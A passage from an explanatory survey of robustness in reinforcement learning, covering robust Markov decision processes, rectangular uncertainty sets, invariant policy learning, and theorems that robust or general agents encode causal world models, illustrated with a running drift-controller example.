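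In the running example, let the drift d again lie anywhere between −1 and 1. A's worst final miss is 10, B's is about 2, and C's is about 0.01. The controllers rank in the same order as under the fraction and distance measures, but the worst miss also measures how badly each one can fail, and we can compute it without assuming which drifts are likely.

### The max-min objective

The standard formulation is the robust Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of a control task, with states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next. The robust version replaces the single table of probabilities with a set of possible tables. The aim is to find

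max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | π, P].

Here π is the policy and P is one possible environment, described by the probability of each next state after each state and action. The uncertainty set 𝒫 is the set of all environments under consideration. E is the average over chance events when policy π runs in environment P, and the sum in brackets is the discounted return. Each policy is scored by its average discounted return in its worst environment, and the best policy has the highest score.

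The formula averages over random events within an environment, such as gusts with known odds, but takes the worst case over the environments that might be the real one. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) describes a decision maker who uses this formula as risk neutral but ambiguity averse.

Researchers often describe the minimum as the choice of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the environment. The order matters because if the adversary picked first, the best response would be a policy tailored to that environment, like the scripts of the engineer who knew the drift in advance.

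The uncertainty set can come from data. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) start from a record of how often each action led from one state to another. The observed frequencies estimate each probability, and the set contains every environment whose probabilities lie within some margin of the estimates, with wider margins for transitions that appear rarely in the record. If this procedure produces a set containing the true environment 95% of the time, the policy has at least a 95% chance of earning at least its computed worst-case return in the true environment.

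### The robust Bellman update

Checking every policy against every environment is hopeless in all but tiny problems. Algorithms instead build up the answer from one-step decisions, using a modified form of the Bellman equation, the basic equation of reinforcement learning. The value v(s) of a state s is the return that the agent can secure from there. The robust update revises an estimate of it as follows:

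new v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s,a) of Σ p(s′)·[r(s,a,s′) + γ·v(s′)].

The set 𝒫(s,a) contains the possible probability distributions over the next state s′ after action a in state s, and the sum runs over all next states. The ordinary Bellman update is the same without the minimum.

Suppose a robot must choose between a hard push and a gentle one. Both earn a reward of 1, and the robot ends up either upright, a state with a value of 10, or fallen, a state with a value of 0. The hard push probably keeps it upright 95% of the time, but the figure could be as low as 60%. The gentle push probably keeps it upright 90% of the time, and at least 85%. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary update uses the likely figures and selects the hard push, at 1 + 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 9.55 against 9.1 for the gentle one. The robust update uses the worst case for each action, which is 6.4 for the hard push and 8.65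 for the gentle one. It selects the gentle push, so the state's new value is 8.65.

The algorithm does this for every state, then repeats the round with the new values. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its initial size after 44 rounds. The robust policy then takes the action that attains the maximum in each state.

We can apply the same reasoning backwards through the running example, with the final miss as the quantity to minimize. If the position before the last command is x, a command u followed by the worst drift between −1 and 1 gives a miss of |x + u| + 1. The best choice is u = −x, which guarantees a miss of at most 1. The controller can guarantee this from any position, so the earlier commands make no difference, and the best guarantee for the whole task is 1.

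But C guarantees a miss of about 0.01. The discrepancy arises because the update lets the drift take a new worst value at each step, whereas C's guarantee assumes the drift is constant.

### Rectangularity

The update is valid when the uncertainty set is rectangular. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently of the others. The name comes from geometry, since any horizontal position in a rectangle can be combined with any vertical position. The update takes a separate minimum for each state and action, and rectangularity ensures that these minimizing choices together form one environment in the set.

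Physical conditions usually violate the rectangularity assumption. Gravity is the same at every pole angle, and a constant drift is the same at every position. Making the set rectangular therefore adds environments that the designer may know to be impossible.

In the running example, it allows the drift to depend on the position. This doesn't change the worst results for A and B, because a constant drift at the end of the range already produces them. C's worst result becomes much worse. Suppose the drift is −1 at position 10 and +1 everywhere else. C's first move takes it to 4, so it infers a drift of −1. From then on, it adds 1 to each command to cancel that drift, but the actual drift is now +1. The next position is 4/2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so C stays at 4 until the end.

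| Controller | Worst miss, constant drift | Worst miss, drift that depends on position |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | about 2 | about 2 |
| C | about 0.01 | 4 |

B now ranks above C. C's lower rank reflects a real risk if the wind on the hillside varies from place to place, but it is an artefact of the mathematics if the wind is steady.

One of Grand-Clément's examples shows how large the artefact can be. It is in effect a machine with two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other nothing, and the agent does not know which is which. The agent presses a button every second step and sees the result one step later. With γ = 0.9, always pressing the good button would give a return of about 4.74. Pressing a button at random first, then using the result to keep to the good one, gives about 4.29 on average, whichever button is good. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, however,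 the adversary can set each button separately so that neither gives a reward, and no policy can guarantee more than 0.

A weaker assumption, s-rectangularity, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but not for each action. The two buttons can then remain opposites. The theory also usually requires the set to be convex, which means adding every mixture of its members, including a machine on which each button gives a reward half the time. There is nothing to learn on that machine, and the best guarantee is about 2.37, which the agent gets by pressing a button at random every time. The best policy may have to randomise under s-rectangularity, but it never needs to under (s,a)-rectangularity.

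*On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) states that restricting the adversary generally makes the guaranteed return less conservative but the problem harder to solve. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a single given policy can be NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no fast general method. In the proof Grand-Clément presents, the only reward is at the starting state, so the worst case keeps the agent away from that state for as long as possible. This amounts to finding a route that visits every other state exactly once before returning, which is a classic hard problem. He also proves that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set, with mixtures included, is s-rectangular.

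Some researchers have looked for uncertainty sets that are more realistic but still solvable. In one family, a few shared factors determine the transition probabilities in every state, and the adversary varies those factors. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) reports that the usual methods work for such sets if the reward does not depend on the next state. But Grand-Clément shows that, under this condition, every policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst-case return as if the adversary chose the probabilities separately for each state and action. The shared factors therefore do not make the guarantee any less pessimistic.

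When the policy is a neural network, there are usually too many states to update one by one. A common approximation is to train a second policy to lower the first one's return by controlling the environment's parameters. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez note that this requires balancing the two policies' abilities. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) avoids the second network by estimating worst-case performance from the trajectories that standard training already collects.

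### Averages and distributions

An alternative is to maximise the average return over environments:

max over π of E over P drawn from ν of E[return | π, P],

where ν is a probability distribution over environments. Domain randomisation, a popular method for moving policies from simulators to robots, varies the simulator's settings at random during training. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it therefore optimises for the average case rather than the worst. (What a policy learns from such training is a matter for the section on adaptation.) In the running example, with all drifts between −1 and 1 equally likely, the average misses are 5 for A, about 1 for B and about 0.01 for C.

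The average objective is less pessimistic than the worst-case objective, but it requires a weight for each environment. It is also no easier to solve exactly. If one environment is drawn at random at the start and stays fixed for the whole run, finding the best policy is intractable in general, even with only two possible environments.

Distributionally robust objectives are in between. The designer specifies a set 𝒱 of plausible distributions, and the policy has to do well under the worst of them:

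max over π of min over ν in 𝒱 of E over P drawn from ν of E[return | π, P].

If 𝒱 contains a single distribution, this is the average objective. If 𝒱 contains every distribution over 𝒫, this is the worst-case objective, because the adversary can put all the probability on the worst environment. A set between these extremes represents partial confidence in the weights.

This flexibility depends on how long each environment lasts. Many papers assume that the environment is drawn afresh at every step, independently for each state. Grand-Clément shows that only the average transition probabilities then matter, and that if the set of possible averages is closed and convex, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust problem with an s-rectangular set. The assumption is reasonable for wind that changes at every step, but it loses information when a motor stays either weak or strong all day.

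### Disturbances to actions and observations

The uncertainty can also concern the agent's own actions and observations. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019) defined two objectives for disturbed actions. In the first, an adversary takes over with probability α at each step and performs the worst possible action. In the second, the agent chooses a, the adversary chooses ā, and the environment receives the mixture (1 − α)a + αā. They compare the first to a sudden push and the second to a constant interfering force, such as extra weight on a robot. They prove that the first is a special case of a robust Markov decision process with a rectangular uncertainty set, which is determined by α.

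In the running example with a gain of 1, a drift of d has the same effect as adding d to every command, so robustness to drift is the same as robustness to an additive disturbance of the action.

For disturbed observations, Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, used a noise rule T, which gives the probability of each reading when the true state is x. The policy acts on the reading, while the environment responds according to the true state. Their measure is

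ρ(π, T) = J(π) − J(⟨π, T⟩),

where J(π) is the expected return with perfect readings and J(⟨π, T⟩) is the expected return when the same policy receives noisy ones. They call this difference the robustness regret. Regret more often means the gap between a policy's return and the best return possible in that environment, which is a different quantity, because ρ compares a policy only with itself.

A policy with ρ = 0 is maximally robust by this definition. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that every constant policy, one that behaves the same way in every state, is maximally robust to every kind of observation noise. Controller A is constant, so a broken sensor does not worsen its performance, but it still misses by 10 when the drift is 1.

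### Invariance and level of performance

A policy can be invariant and still perform badly. A cart-pole policy that always drops the pole at step 20 is perfectly invariant, but it always fails. Three hypothetical policies are tested in ten equally weighted conditions. The first returns 10 in nine conditions and 0 in the tenth, the second returns 6 in all ten, and the third returns 1 in all ten.

| Policy | Average return | Worst return | Best minus worst | Conditions with a return of at least 5 |
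|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven (10 or 0) | 9 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| Steady at 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Steady at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The uneven policy has the best average return, and the policy steady at 6 has the best worst case. A measure of invariance, such as the gap between the best and worst returns, gives its top score to both the policy steady at 6 and the one steady at 1, which is nearly useless. The fraction of conditions in which a policy succeeds depends on the return required for success. If the required return is at least 5, the policy steady at 6 ranks first. If it is at least 8, the uneven policy succeeds in 90% of conditions and the other two never do.

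A distributionally robust objective can favour either of the two better policies. Suppose the adversary can raise the probability of the bad condition from 0.1 to as high as q. The uneven policy's worst-case expected return is then 10(1 − q), which is above 6 when q is below 0.4.

Invariance is useful only if performance is acceptable. An outcome such as "the pole stays up" already defines acceptable performance, so a policy that always fails does not count as robust. The acceptable level has to be stated separately when the score is a return.

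### Is the worst case too cautious?

The main objection to worst-case objectives is that one bad condition decides the comparison, however unlikely it is. In the table, they rank the policy that always scores 1 above the uneven one, although the uneven policy does ten times better in nine conditions out of ten. If the uncertainty set is large enough, it includes an environment in which every policy fails, and the objective then can't distinguish between policies.

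Training against an adversary does not always reduce performance in practice. Tessler and colleagues found that their action-robust training improved results on simulated robots even without disturbances, and they suggest that it acts as regularisation, which keeps a learner from fitting its training conditions too closely. In *Learning Robust Options* (2018), Mankowitz, Mann and colleagues reported that robust training helped neural-network policies generalise over a much broader range of dynamics. These results don't remove the problem of a badly chosen set of environments.

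The most direct reply is to use a smaller set. If the set is built from data, its margins shrink as observations accumulate, so the policy is cautious only where data are scarce. Another option is to limit how often the adversary can act. In the "lightning does not strike twice" model, which Grand-Clément describes, the environment may depart from its normal behaviour at most k times in a run. If the drift in the running example is normally zero and may take a value between −1 and 1 for one step, A's worst miss is 1, B's is about 1.01 and C's is about 2, because C responds to a gust at the first step as if it were a lasting wind. This makes A, the script, the best of the three. A practical drawback is that the model assumes the agent knows how many departures have already happened, which it may not be able to infer from the states it observes.

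Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust the adversary's strength during training. They argue that an attack of fixed strength is either too destructive or too conservative, since its effects compound over a run. From each state, their attacks let the agent recover a fraction α of the gap between the worst-case and normal returns. For example, if the normal return is 100 and the worst attack would reduce it to 20, α = 0.5 keeps a return of 60 achievable. With intermediate values of α, the trained policies withstood disturbances of many sizes and kept their normal performance.

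Engineers can also wait until after training to decide how cautious a policy should be. Herremans and colleagues start with a trained policy and a learned model that predicts the next state. At each step, their program uses the model to plan ahead. It shifts each predicted state towards states with a lower estimated return, staying within a set radius, and then chooses an action that does well under these pessimistic predictions. The networks' weights stay fixed, so an engineer can change the radius without retraining.

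The experiments tested the method on two simulated machines, a one-legged hopper and a robot arm, with five separately trained policies for each and 20 episodes per policy. They varied the hopper's torso mass and friction, and the arm's damping and gear ratio. In every case, performance fell less than with the original policy. The hopper's results were stable with a radius between 0.045 and 0.075 but deteriorated at 0.12, so too much pessimism did harm here as well. On the arm, planning ahead without pessimism accounted for a good part of the gain.

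The extra computation took 0.09 to 0.15 seconds per step for the hopper, depending on the graphics processor, and 0.014 to 0.024 seconds for the arm. The hopper timings used predictions 20 steps ahead, although the chosen setting was 40. Herremans and colleagues also acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee. Its adversary aims for states with a low value under normal conditions, which may not be the worst states once conditions have changed. The method is therefore a practical way to make a policy more cautious, but it does not solve the max-min problem.

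Jarne Ornia and colleagues keep robustness as an objective but rank it below return. Their lexicographic method first finds the best return it can, then searches for the most robust policy whose return is within a tolerance ε of that best. This rules out useless constant policies as long as ε is small. On a grid world where the agent must cross lava to reach a target, a standard learning algorithm scored 0.95 with perfect observations and 0.50 with uniformly distributed noise, while the lexicographic version scored 0.93 and 0.92. On a task with moving obstacles, the standard algorithm fell from 0.91 to 0.23 and the lexicographic one from 0.91 to 0.77.

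Those comparisons used the same kind of noise in the test as in the training objective. When a version trained with bell-curve noise was tested under uniform noise, its performance fell further, to 0.89 on the lava task and 0.61 with the obstacles, but it still did much better than the standard algorithm.

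## Robustness as reliance on causes that stay the same

To compute a worst case, an engineer has to specify the possible environments in advance. Often the engineer has data from only a few of them, and the policy will also have to work in environments that nobody has described. Researchers who take a causal approach think a policy will keep working when the environment changes if it relies on relations that hold in every environment, rather than on correlations specific to training.

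### A stable cue and a spurious one

Suppose the drift in the running example is 0.3 in half of the runs and −0.3 in the other half. The controller has no position sensor and must choose one of two action scripts before it starts. The script u = −1.3 ends exactly at zero if the drift is 0.3, and the script u = −0.7 ends exactly at zero if the drift is −0.3. The wrong script ends 6 units from zero.

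The controller can see two cues, a windsock and a door. The windsock points in the direction of the drift on 75% of runs at both the training site and the test site, because gusts sometimes swing it the wrong way. At the training site, the caretaker usually opens the door when the drift is positive and shuts it when the drift is negative, so the door indicates the right script on 90% of runs. At the test site, the caretaker usually does the opposite, so the door indicates the right script on only 10% of runs.

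Following the door works best in training. Combining the cues doesn't help if their errors are independent, because when the cues disagree, the door is right three times as often as the windsock (0.9 × 0.25 against 0.1 × 0.75). A learner that maximises its success in training will therefore ignore the windsock, and its success rate will fall from 90% in training to 10% at the test site. A policy that follows the windsock succeeds on 75% of runs at both sites.

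No policy based on these cues can guarantee more than 75% success. In an equal mixture of runs from the two sites, with no record of which site each run came from, the door is right half the time and is therefore useless, so the best possible success rate is the windsock's 75%. A policy that beat 75% at each site would also beat it in this mixture, which is impossible.

Neither cue causes the drift. The difference is that the drift moves the windsock by the same physics everywhere, whereas the door's link to the drift runs through one caretaker's habits. Correlations like the door's are called spurious. (They also play a part in goal misgeneralisation, where an agent competently pursues the wrong goal after a change, which a later section discusses.)

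### Invariant policies

*Invariant Policy Learning* (Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues, 2021) develops a general method from this idea. It studies contextual bandits, which are tasks with a single decision per round. The agent observes inputs X, chooses an action A and receives a reward R, which may also depend on hidden variables U. Environments may differ in how X and U arise, but the reward depends on X, U and A in the same way in all of them.

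Their example has one hidden variable and two inputs:

X₁ = γU + noise

X₂ = α + noise

R = β₁X₂ + U + noise if A = 0, and β₂X₂ − U + noise if A = 1.

The numbers γ and α vary between environments. If γ = 1 in training, a positive X₁ suggests a positive U, so the agent learns to choose action 0. If γ = −1 in testing, a positive X₁ suggests a negative U, and the same choice does harm. X₁ is therefore like the door. X₂ is the stable input, because its effect on the reward is the same in every environment even though its average changes.

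A set S of inputs is invariant if, for an agent whose policy uses only those inputs, the reward does not depend on the environment once we know their values. An invariant policy is one that uses only the inputs in such a set. It follows that

E_e[R | X_S = x] = E_f[R | X_S = x]

for any environments e and f and any input values x. Here E_e is the average in environment e, and X_S stands for the inputs in S.

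The main theorem concerns the invariant policy that earns the most in the training environments. Under the assumptions below, no policy of any kind has a higher expected reward in its worst environment, so this policy solves the max-min problem of the previous section. The assumptions are:

- Every combination of input values can occur in every environment, so the policy never has to extrapolate.
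- At least one invariant set exists.
- Every hidden variable affects the reward directly, which allows the training data to show which of several invariant sets is best.
- Every environment has a partner with the same distribution of observed inputs, in which the unstable inputs carry no information about the hidden variables.

The equation above means that, among invariant policies, the best action for given inputs is the same in every environment, so the best policy in training is also the best in testing. This policy earns the same reward in any environment and its partner, because its inputs have the same distribution and predict the same rewards in both. A policy that also uses unstable inputs gains nothing from them in the partner environment, so it cannot do better than the invariant policy there. Its worst case is therefore no better than the invariant policy's.

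The assumption about partners is the most open to doubt. In the door example, the partner is a site where the door is right half the time. If caretakers everywhere had habits that made the door right on at least 80% of runs, no such site would exist, and following the door would be better than following the windsock even in the worst case. Without the last two assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that the invariant policy does at least as well in every environment as any policy that always takes the same action.

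Saengkyongam and colleagues also prove that invariance is unnecessary when nothing relevant is hidden. If the drift were one of the controller's inputs, ordinary training on the pooled data would be enough.

To apply the method, a learner has to find out which inputs are invariant. Suppose the training data came from two sites, where the door was right on 95% and 85% of runs. The pooled figure is 90%, so the door looks more reliable than the windsock. But a learner that keeps the data from each site separate can detect that the door's reliability varies while the windsock's stays at 75%. If both sites had employed the same caretaker, the door would have looked stable too. The method therefore has to assume that a relation that holds across the training environments also holds in the others, which training data alone cannot confirm.

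If the policy that collected the data used an unstable input, the environment affects the reward through the choice of action, so even a good set of inputs can appear unstable. Saengkyongam and colleagues therefore resample the data to imitate a policy that uses only the inputs they are testing. They apply their framework to doses of the drug warfarin, with patients' recorded features as the inputs, genetic factors as the hidden variables, and the continent where the data were collected as a stand-in for the environment.

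### Stable inputs, stable actions and stable outcomes

"Invariant" can describe a policy's actions, the outcome, or the relation between the policy's inputs and its reward. One of these can be invariant while another varies, as with the controllers when the drift is 0.3 or −0.3 and the gain is 1.

| Controller | What it relies on | Commands | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing it observes | Same for both drifts | Never (ends at 3 or −3) |
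| Door follower | A relation that changes between sites | Depend on the door | 90%, then 10% |
| Windsock follower | A relation that is the same at both sites | Depend on the windsock | 75% at both |
| C | How far its first command moves it | Depend on the drift | Always |

A keeps its actions the same, while C keeps its outcome the same. The windsock follower has the same success rate at every site, but it still fails on a quarter of runs, so a stable relation does not guarantee a good result.

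A policy's success rate can change even when the relation it relies on stays the same. Suppose the windsock is right on 90% of runs when the wind lifts it fully and on 60% when it hangs limp. If each happens half the time, a policy that follows the windsock succeeds on 75% of runs. At a site where it hangs limp on 80% of runs, the success rate drops to 66%, although the windsock is as reliable in each position as before.

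C also depends on a relation that can fail, since it responds to a weak motor as if it were drift. Feedback does not remove the problem of spurious cues, because the effects of a controller's own actions can also be misleading.

### From low regret to a causal model

Relying on stable relations can make a policy robust. A stronger claim is that any sufficiently robust agent must have learned how its environment works. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 theorem, often summarised as "every good regulator must be a model of the system", does not establish this. The theorem counts even a policy that assigns the same action to every state as a model, and such a policy need not contain any information about the system.

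Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a more definite result in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the environment by a causal Bayesian network. This is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. An intervention is a change imposed from outside. Their theorem uses local interventions, which replace each value of a variable with another according to a rule that ignores the other variables. Examples are fixing a variable at one value, shifting it by a constant, and swapping true for false. The environment can also apply one of several interventions at random, which they call a mixture.

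The agent makes one decision and receives a utility, which is another word for reward. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine the utility. A weather forecast meets this condition because it does not change the weather.
- No single policy is best under every distribution of the environment's variables. Richens and Everitt call this domain dependence.
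- The agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on the environment's variables, including hidden ones.
- The agent knows which intervention has occurred.

The last assumption makes the theorem stronger. An agent that copes with unannounced changes could cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so the result applies to both.

If the agent is optimal under all these changes, its policies determine the whole causal network upstream of the utility, including its arrows and probabilities. If its regret is at most δ, its policies determine an approximate network. The errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ when δ is small, and arrows for weak effects may be missing. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as an environment where one variable changes the spread of another but never its average, and so never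 affects the best decision.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. The numbers below come from a small example in Ceriscioli and Mohan's *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, recast here as a bet on the weather that pays 1 for a correct guess. The chance of dry weather is 0.7 when the air pressure is high and 0.1 when it is low. An observer who knows the payoffs but not these probabilities can recover them from the agent's bets.

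1. The observer announces that the pressure will be high, and the agent bets on dry weather.
2. The observer looks for a change that would reverse the bet, such as making rain certain.
3. The observer announces a mixture. With probability q the pressure is high, and otherwise rain is certain. A bet on dry weather now wins with probability 0.7q, and a bet on rain with probability 1 − 0.7q. These are equal at q = 5/7, so the agent switches there.
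4. The observer tries many values of q, finds the switch at 5/7, and calculates the chance of dry weather under high pressure as 1/(2q) = 0.7.
5. The observer repeats the procedure for low pressure and gets 0.1. The chance of dry weather has changed with the pressure, so pressure affects the weather.

In a larger network, the observer starts with the direct causes of the utility and works back to their causes. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition the same way. To keep control of the utility when its causes change, an agent must account for how those causes work, then for what affects them, and so on upstream.

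Imperfect agents make the switch point less precise. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch anywhere between q = 0.68 and q = 0.75, and the observer will estimate the 0.7 as somewhere between 0.67 and 0.74.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated an agent that chose at random between two decisions whenever the worse one was within the regret bound. With a bound of 30% of the difference in expected utility between the decisions, the method identified the right causal direction about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment shows that the method tolerates fairly large errors, but it did not use trained agents. The program calculated the best decision from the true probabilities and then added mistakes.

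Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under known changes. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops this for unknown changes in tasks where the agent sees only part of the state. The agent tracks the probabilities of both the hidden state and the change that has occurred. The best achievable return keeps the mathematical form that standard planning methods require.

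Low regret is a different requirement from good worst-case performance. Following the windsock is the best worst-case policy for a controller that does not know which site it is at. One that did know could follow the door at the training site and do the opposite at the test site, succeeding on 90% of runs at both. The windsock follower therefore has a regret of 15 percentage points at each site. Richens and Everitt's ideal agent knows how the unstable relation has changed and exploits it, instead of ignoring it as an invariant policy does.

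### When actions affect the environment

Richens and Everitt's first assumption excludes most control tasks. In cart-pole, for example, a push affects the reward by moving the cart and pole. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to such tasks. They use "mediation" to mean an action's influence on the utility through the environment.

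Their earlier paper uses the example of an automatic sprinkler. The month affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. The agent sees the month, decides whether to turn on the sprinkler, and receives a reward for wet grass minus a penalty for using water. Its decision changes one of the variables that determine its reward.

The earlier paper assumes that the observer knows the list of variables, the utility function, which variables the agent observes, and the decision's direct effects, including their other causes and their probabilities. It also assumes that the agent is optimal under every mixture of local interventions, and that no single decision is best for all values of the variables that determine the utility.

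The proof again uses switch points. The algorithm starts with a direct cause of the utility and finds a path from it to the utility. It fixes all variables off that path, then changes one possible cause of the starting variable at a time. If the starting variable's probability changes, the algorithm adds an arrow to it from that cause. It then moves upstream and repeats this, skipping the direct effects of the decision, whose probabilities the observer already has. In the sprinkler example, an observer would have to supply the probability of wet grass with and without the sprinkler, and could then recover how the month affects rain.

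For a task with many steps, the method uses two consecutive steps. It treats the earlier decision as a chance event with fixed probabilities and determines how variables at one step affect those at the next. If the environment's rules do not change over time, the rules found from these two steps also apply to all later ones. The observer then needs to know in advance only what the decision affects within the same step. Ceriscioli and Mohan also show that, under certain conditions, one robust agent is enough to recover the causal model of an environment it shares with other agents and to work out the best policies for all of them.

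The extension is important because people most often ask about robust behaviour in control tasks, but its assumptions are demanding. The earlier paper assumes perfectly optimal policies and defers agents with some regret to later work. The algorithm's running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables, and 20 yes-or-no variables already have more than a million combinations of values. The paper illustrates the algorithm on small examples worked by hand, so it provides evidence about what is possible in principle, but not about trained controllers.

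### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the agent's goal instead of its environment. The agent must achieve many different goals while the environment's rules stay fixed. A world model here is an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and action.

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent must see the whole state, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. (Cart-pole fails these conditions, since its state is continuous and a fall ends the episode.) A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The agent's policy then determines each transition probability p with an error of at most

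√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For p = 0.5 and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.07 if the agent is optimal and 0.22 if δ = 0.9. With up to 10,001 sub-goals and δ = 0.9, the error is at most 0.022. Even an agent that often fails must therefore encode accurate probabilities if it meets its guarantee on very long goals.

In the proof, the agent again has a choice. Suppose the earlier robot, whose hard push keeps it upright 95% of the time, can get back up after a fall. An observer wants to infer the 95% from its behaviour.

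1. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. Both require 100 hard pushes from the same state.
2. If the robot first takes action a, it must stay upright after at most k of the pushes. If it first takes action b, it must stay upright after more than k. The first action therefore reveals which result the robot is aiming for.
3. The observer raises k from 0. An optimal robot chooses b while more than k successes is the likelier result, then switches to a at k = 95, the median number of successes.
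4. The observer subtracts a half and divides by 100, which gives an estimate of 0.945.

A less capable robot may switch early or late, so the error depends on δ. Longer goals allow more pushes, which makes the median a more precise estimate.

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal for all goals one step ahead, its policy places no limits on the transition probabilities. The agent only has to know which action is most likely to produce a given result, not how likely that result is. For example, if every action has the same effects, any policy is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

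The theorem also allows large relative errors for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001 and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the error can be more than four times the probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's conditions while knowing almost nothing about a fault that occurs once in a thousand attempts, and such faults may matter a great deal for robustness.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience, ten agents for each amount, and used a simplified algorithm to recover the transition probabilities. The table gives the average error.

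| Experience | Goals of depth 10 | Goals of depth 200 | Goals of depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 steps | 0.171 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 steps | 0.111 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 steps | 0.066 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

Longer goals helped only up to a point, because the method cannot recover what the agent has not learned. All the agents failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's condition, but the average error still fell with experience. This suggests the method works under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

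However, every agent in the experiment had an explicit world model and used it to choose its actions. The experiment therefore shows that an observer can recover such a model from behaviour alone, but not that agents trained without an explicit model develop one.

### Information and mechanism

All three theorems are about information that an observer can recover from a policy. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that anyone who knows how the policy responds to every change can work out the model. This doesn't determine how the agent produces those responses. It might calculate them from an internal model or look them up in an enormous table of the best action for each change. The table would contain the same information, but no part of it would have to resemble a causal diagram.

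The result also depends on what the observer knows. In the weather example, the agent's behaviour shows only that it switches at q = 5/7. The observer calculates the probability of 0.7 from this switch point, the payoffs and the exact effects of the announced changes. Without the payoffs, the same switch point would be consistent with many different probabilities.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that the agent uses its model to plan. Evidence about how an agent chooses its actions has to come from inside the agent. Richens and Everitt describe an experiment of this kind by Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), who trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network's internal activity contained a representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board,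 even for positions unlike those in training. This is direct evidence that the network used the representation to make its predictions.

An agent with an accurate model might still plan badly with it and fail the theorems' performance conditions. So the theorems can support the claim that a very capable agent's policy encodes a model, but poor performance is not evidence that an agent has none.

### How much variation the theorems assume

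The agents in these theorems cope with far more variation than most tests include. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, swapping its values, fixing it at yes, or fixing it at no. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes low regret for all of these combinations and all their mixtures. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish how much.

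Richens and colleagues state their theorem for all goals up to a given length, but their proof requires only a small set of either-or goals, roughly one for each value of k. Achieving many goals in one environment still requires less causal knowledge than coping with changes to the environment. Suppose two variables change together at each step because one causes the other. An agent that knows how often each combination follows each action can plan perfectly without knowing which variable is the cause. If someone then fixes one of the variables from outside, the agent needs to know whether the other will respond. Success at many goals therefore does not by itself show that an agent will be robust when its environment changes.

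Domain dependence, the assumption that no single policy is best in every environment, also excludes an important kind of robust behaviour. Suppose the drift in the running example stays between −0.49 and 0.49, the gain is 1, and only success or failure counts. B then always succeeds, so its regret is zero. An observer who announced one drift after another would see B use the same rule each time, and would never find a switch point from which to recover a probability. This doesn't contradict the theorems, since they assume domain dependence. But robustness over a limited range is not by itself evidence of a causal model, because a fixed feedback rule may be enough to produce it.

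## Whether a robust policy must adapt

Controller B reaches the target in any drift up to about 0.50 without changing its rule. Some researchers think a well-chosen fixed rule, or sometimes just a well-built body, is enough for robustness. Others would reply that B succeeds only near the conditions it was designed for, and that dependable success comes from learning or adapting.

The dispute is partly about what "robustness" means. Boone, in *Robustness and Modularity*, distinguishes stability from robustness as biologists use the term. A petrol engine runs on air-fuel ratios from about 8:1 to 18:1, so it is stable over that range. To be robust in Boone's sense, it would have to reorganise itself or bring in a spare part, for example by switching to a backup carburettor when the first one failed. By this standard, B is stable but not robust. If robustness means only that the outcome still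 occurs when conditions change, it remains a factual question which changes a fixed rule can survive and which require something more.

### Policies that would have been different

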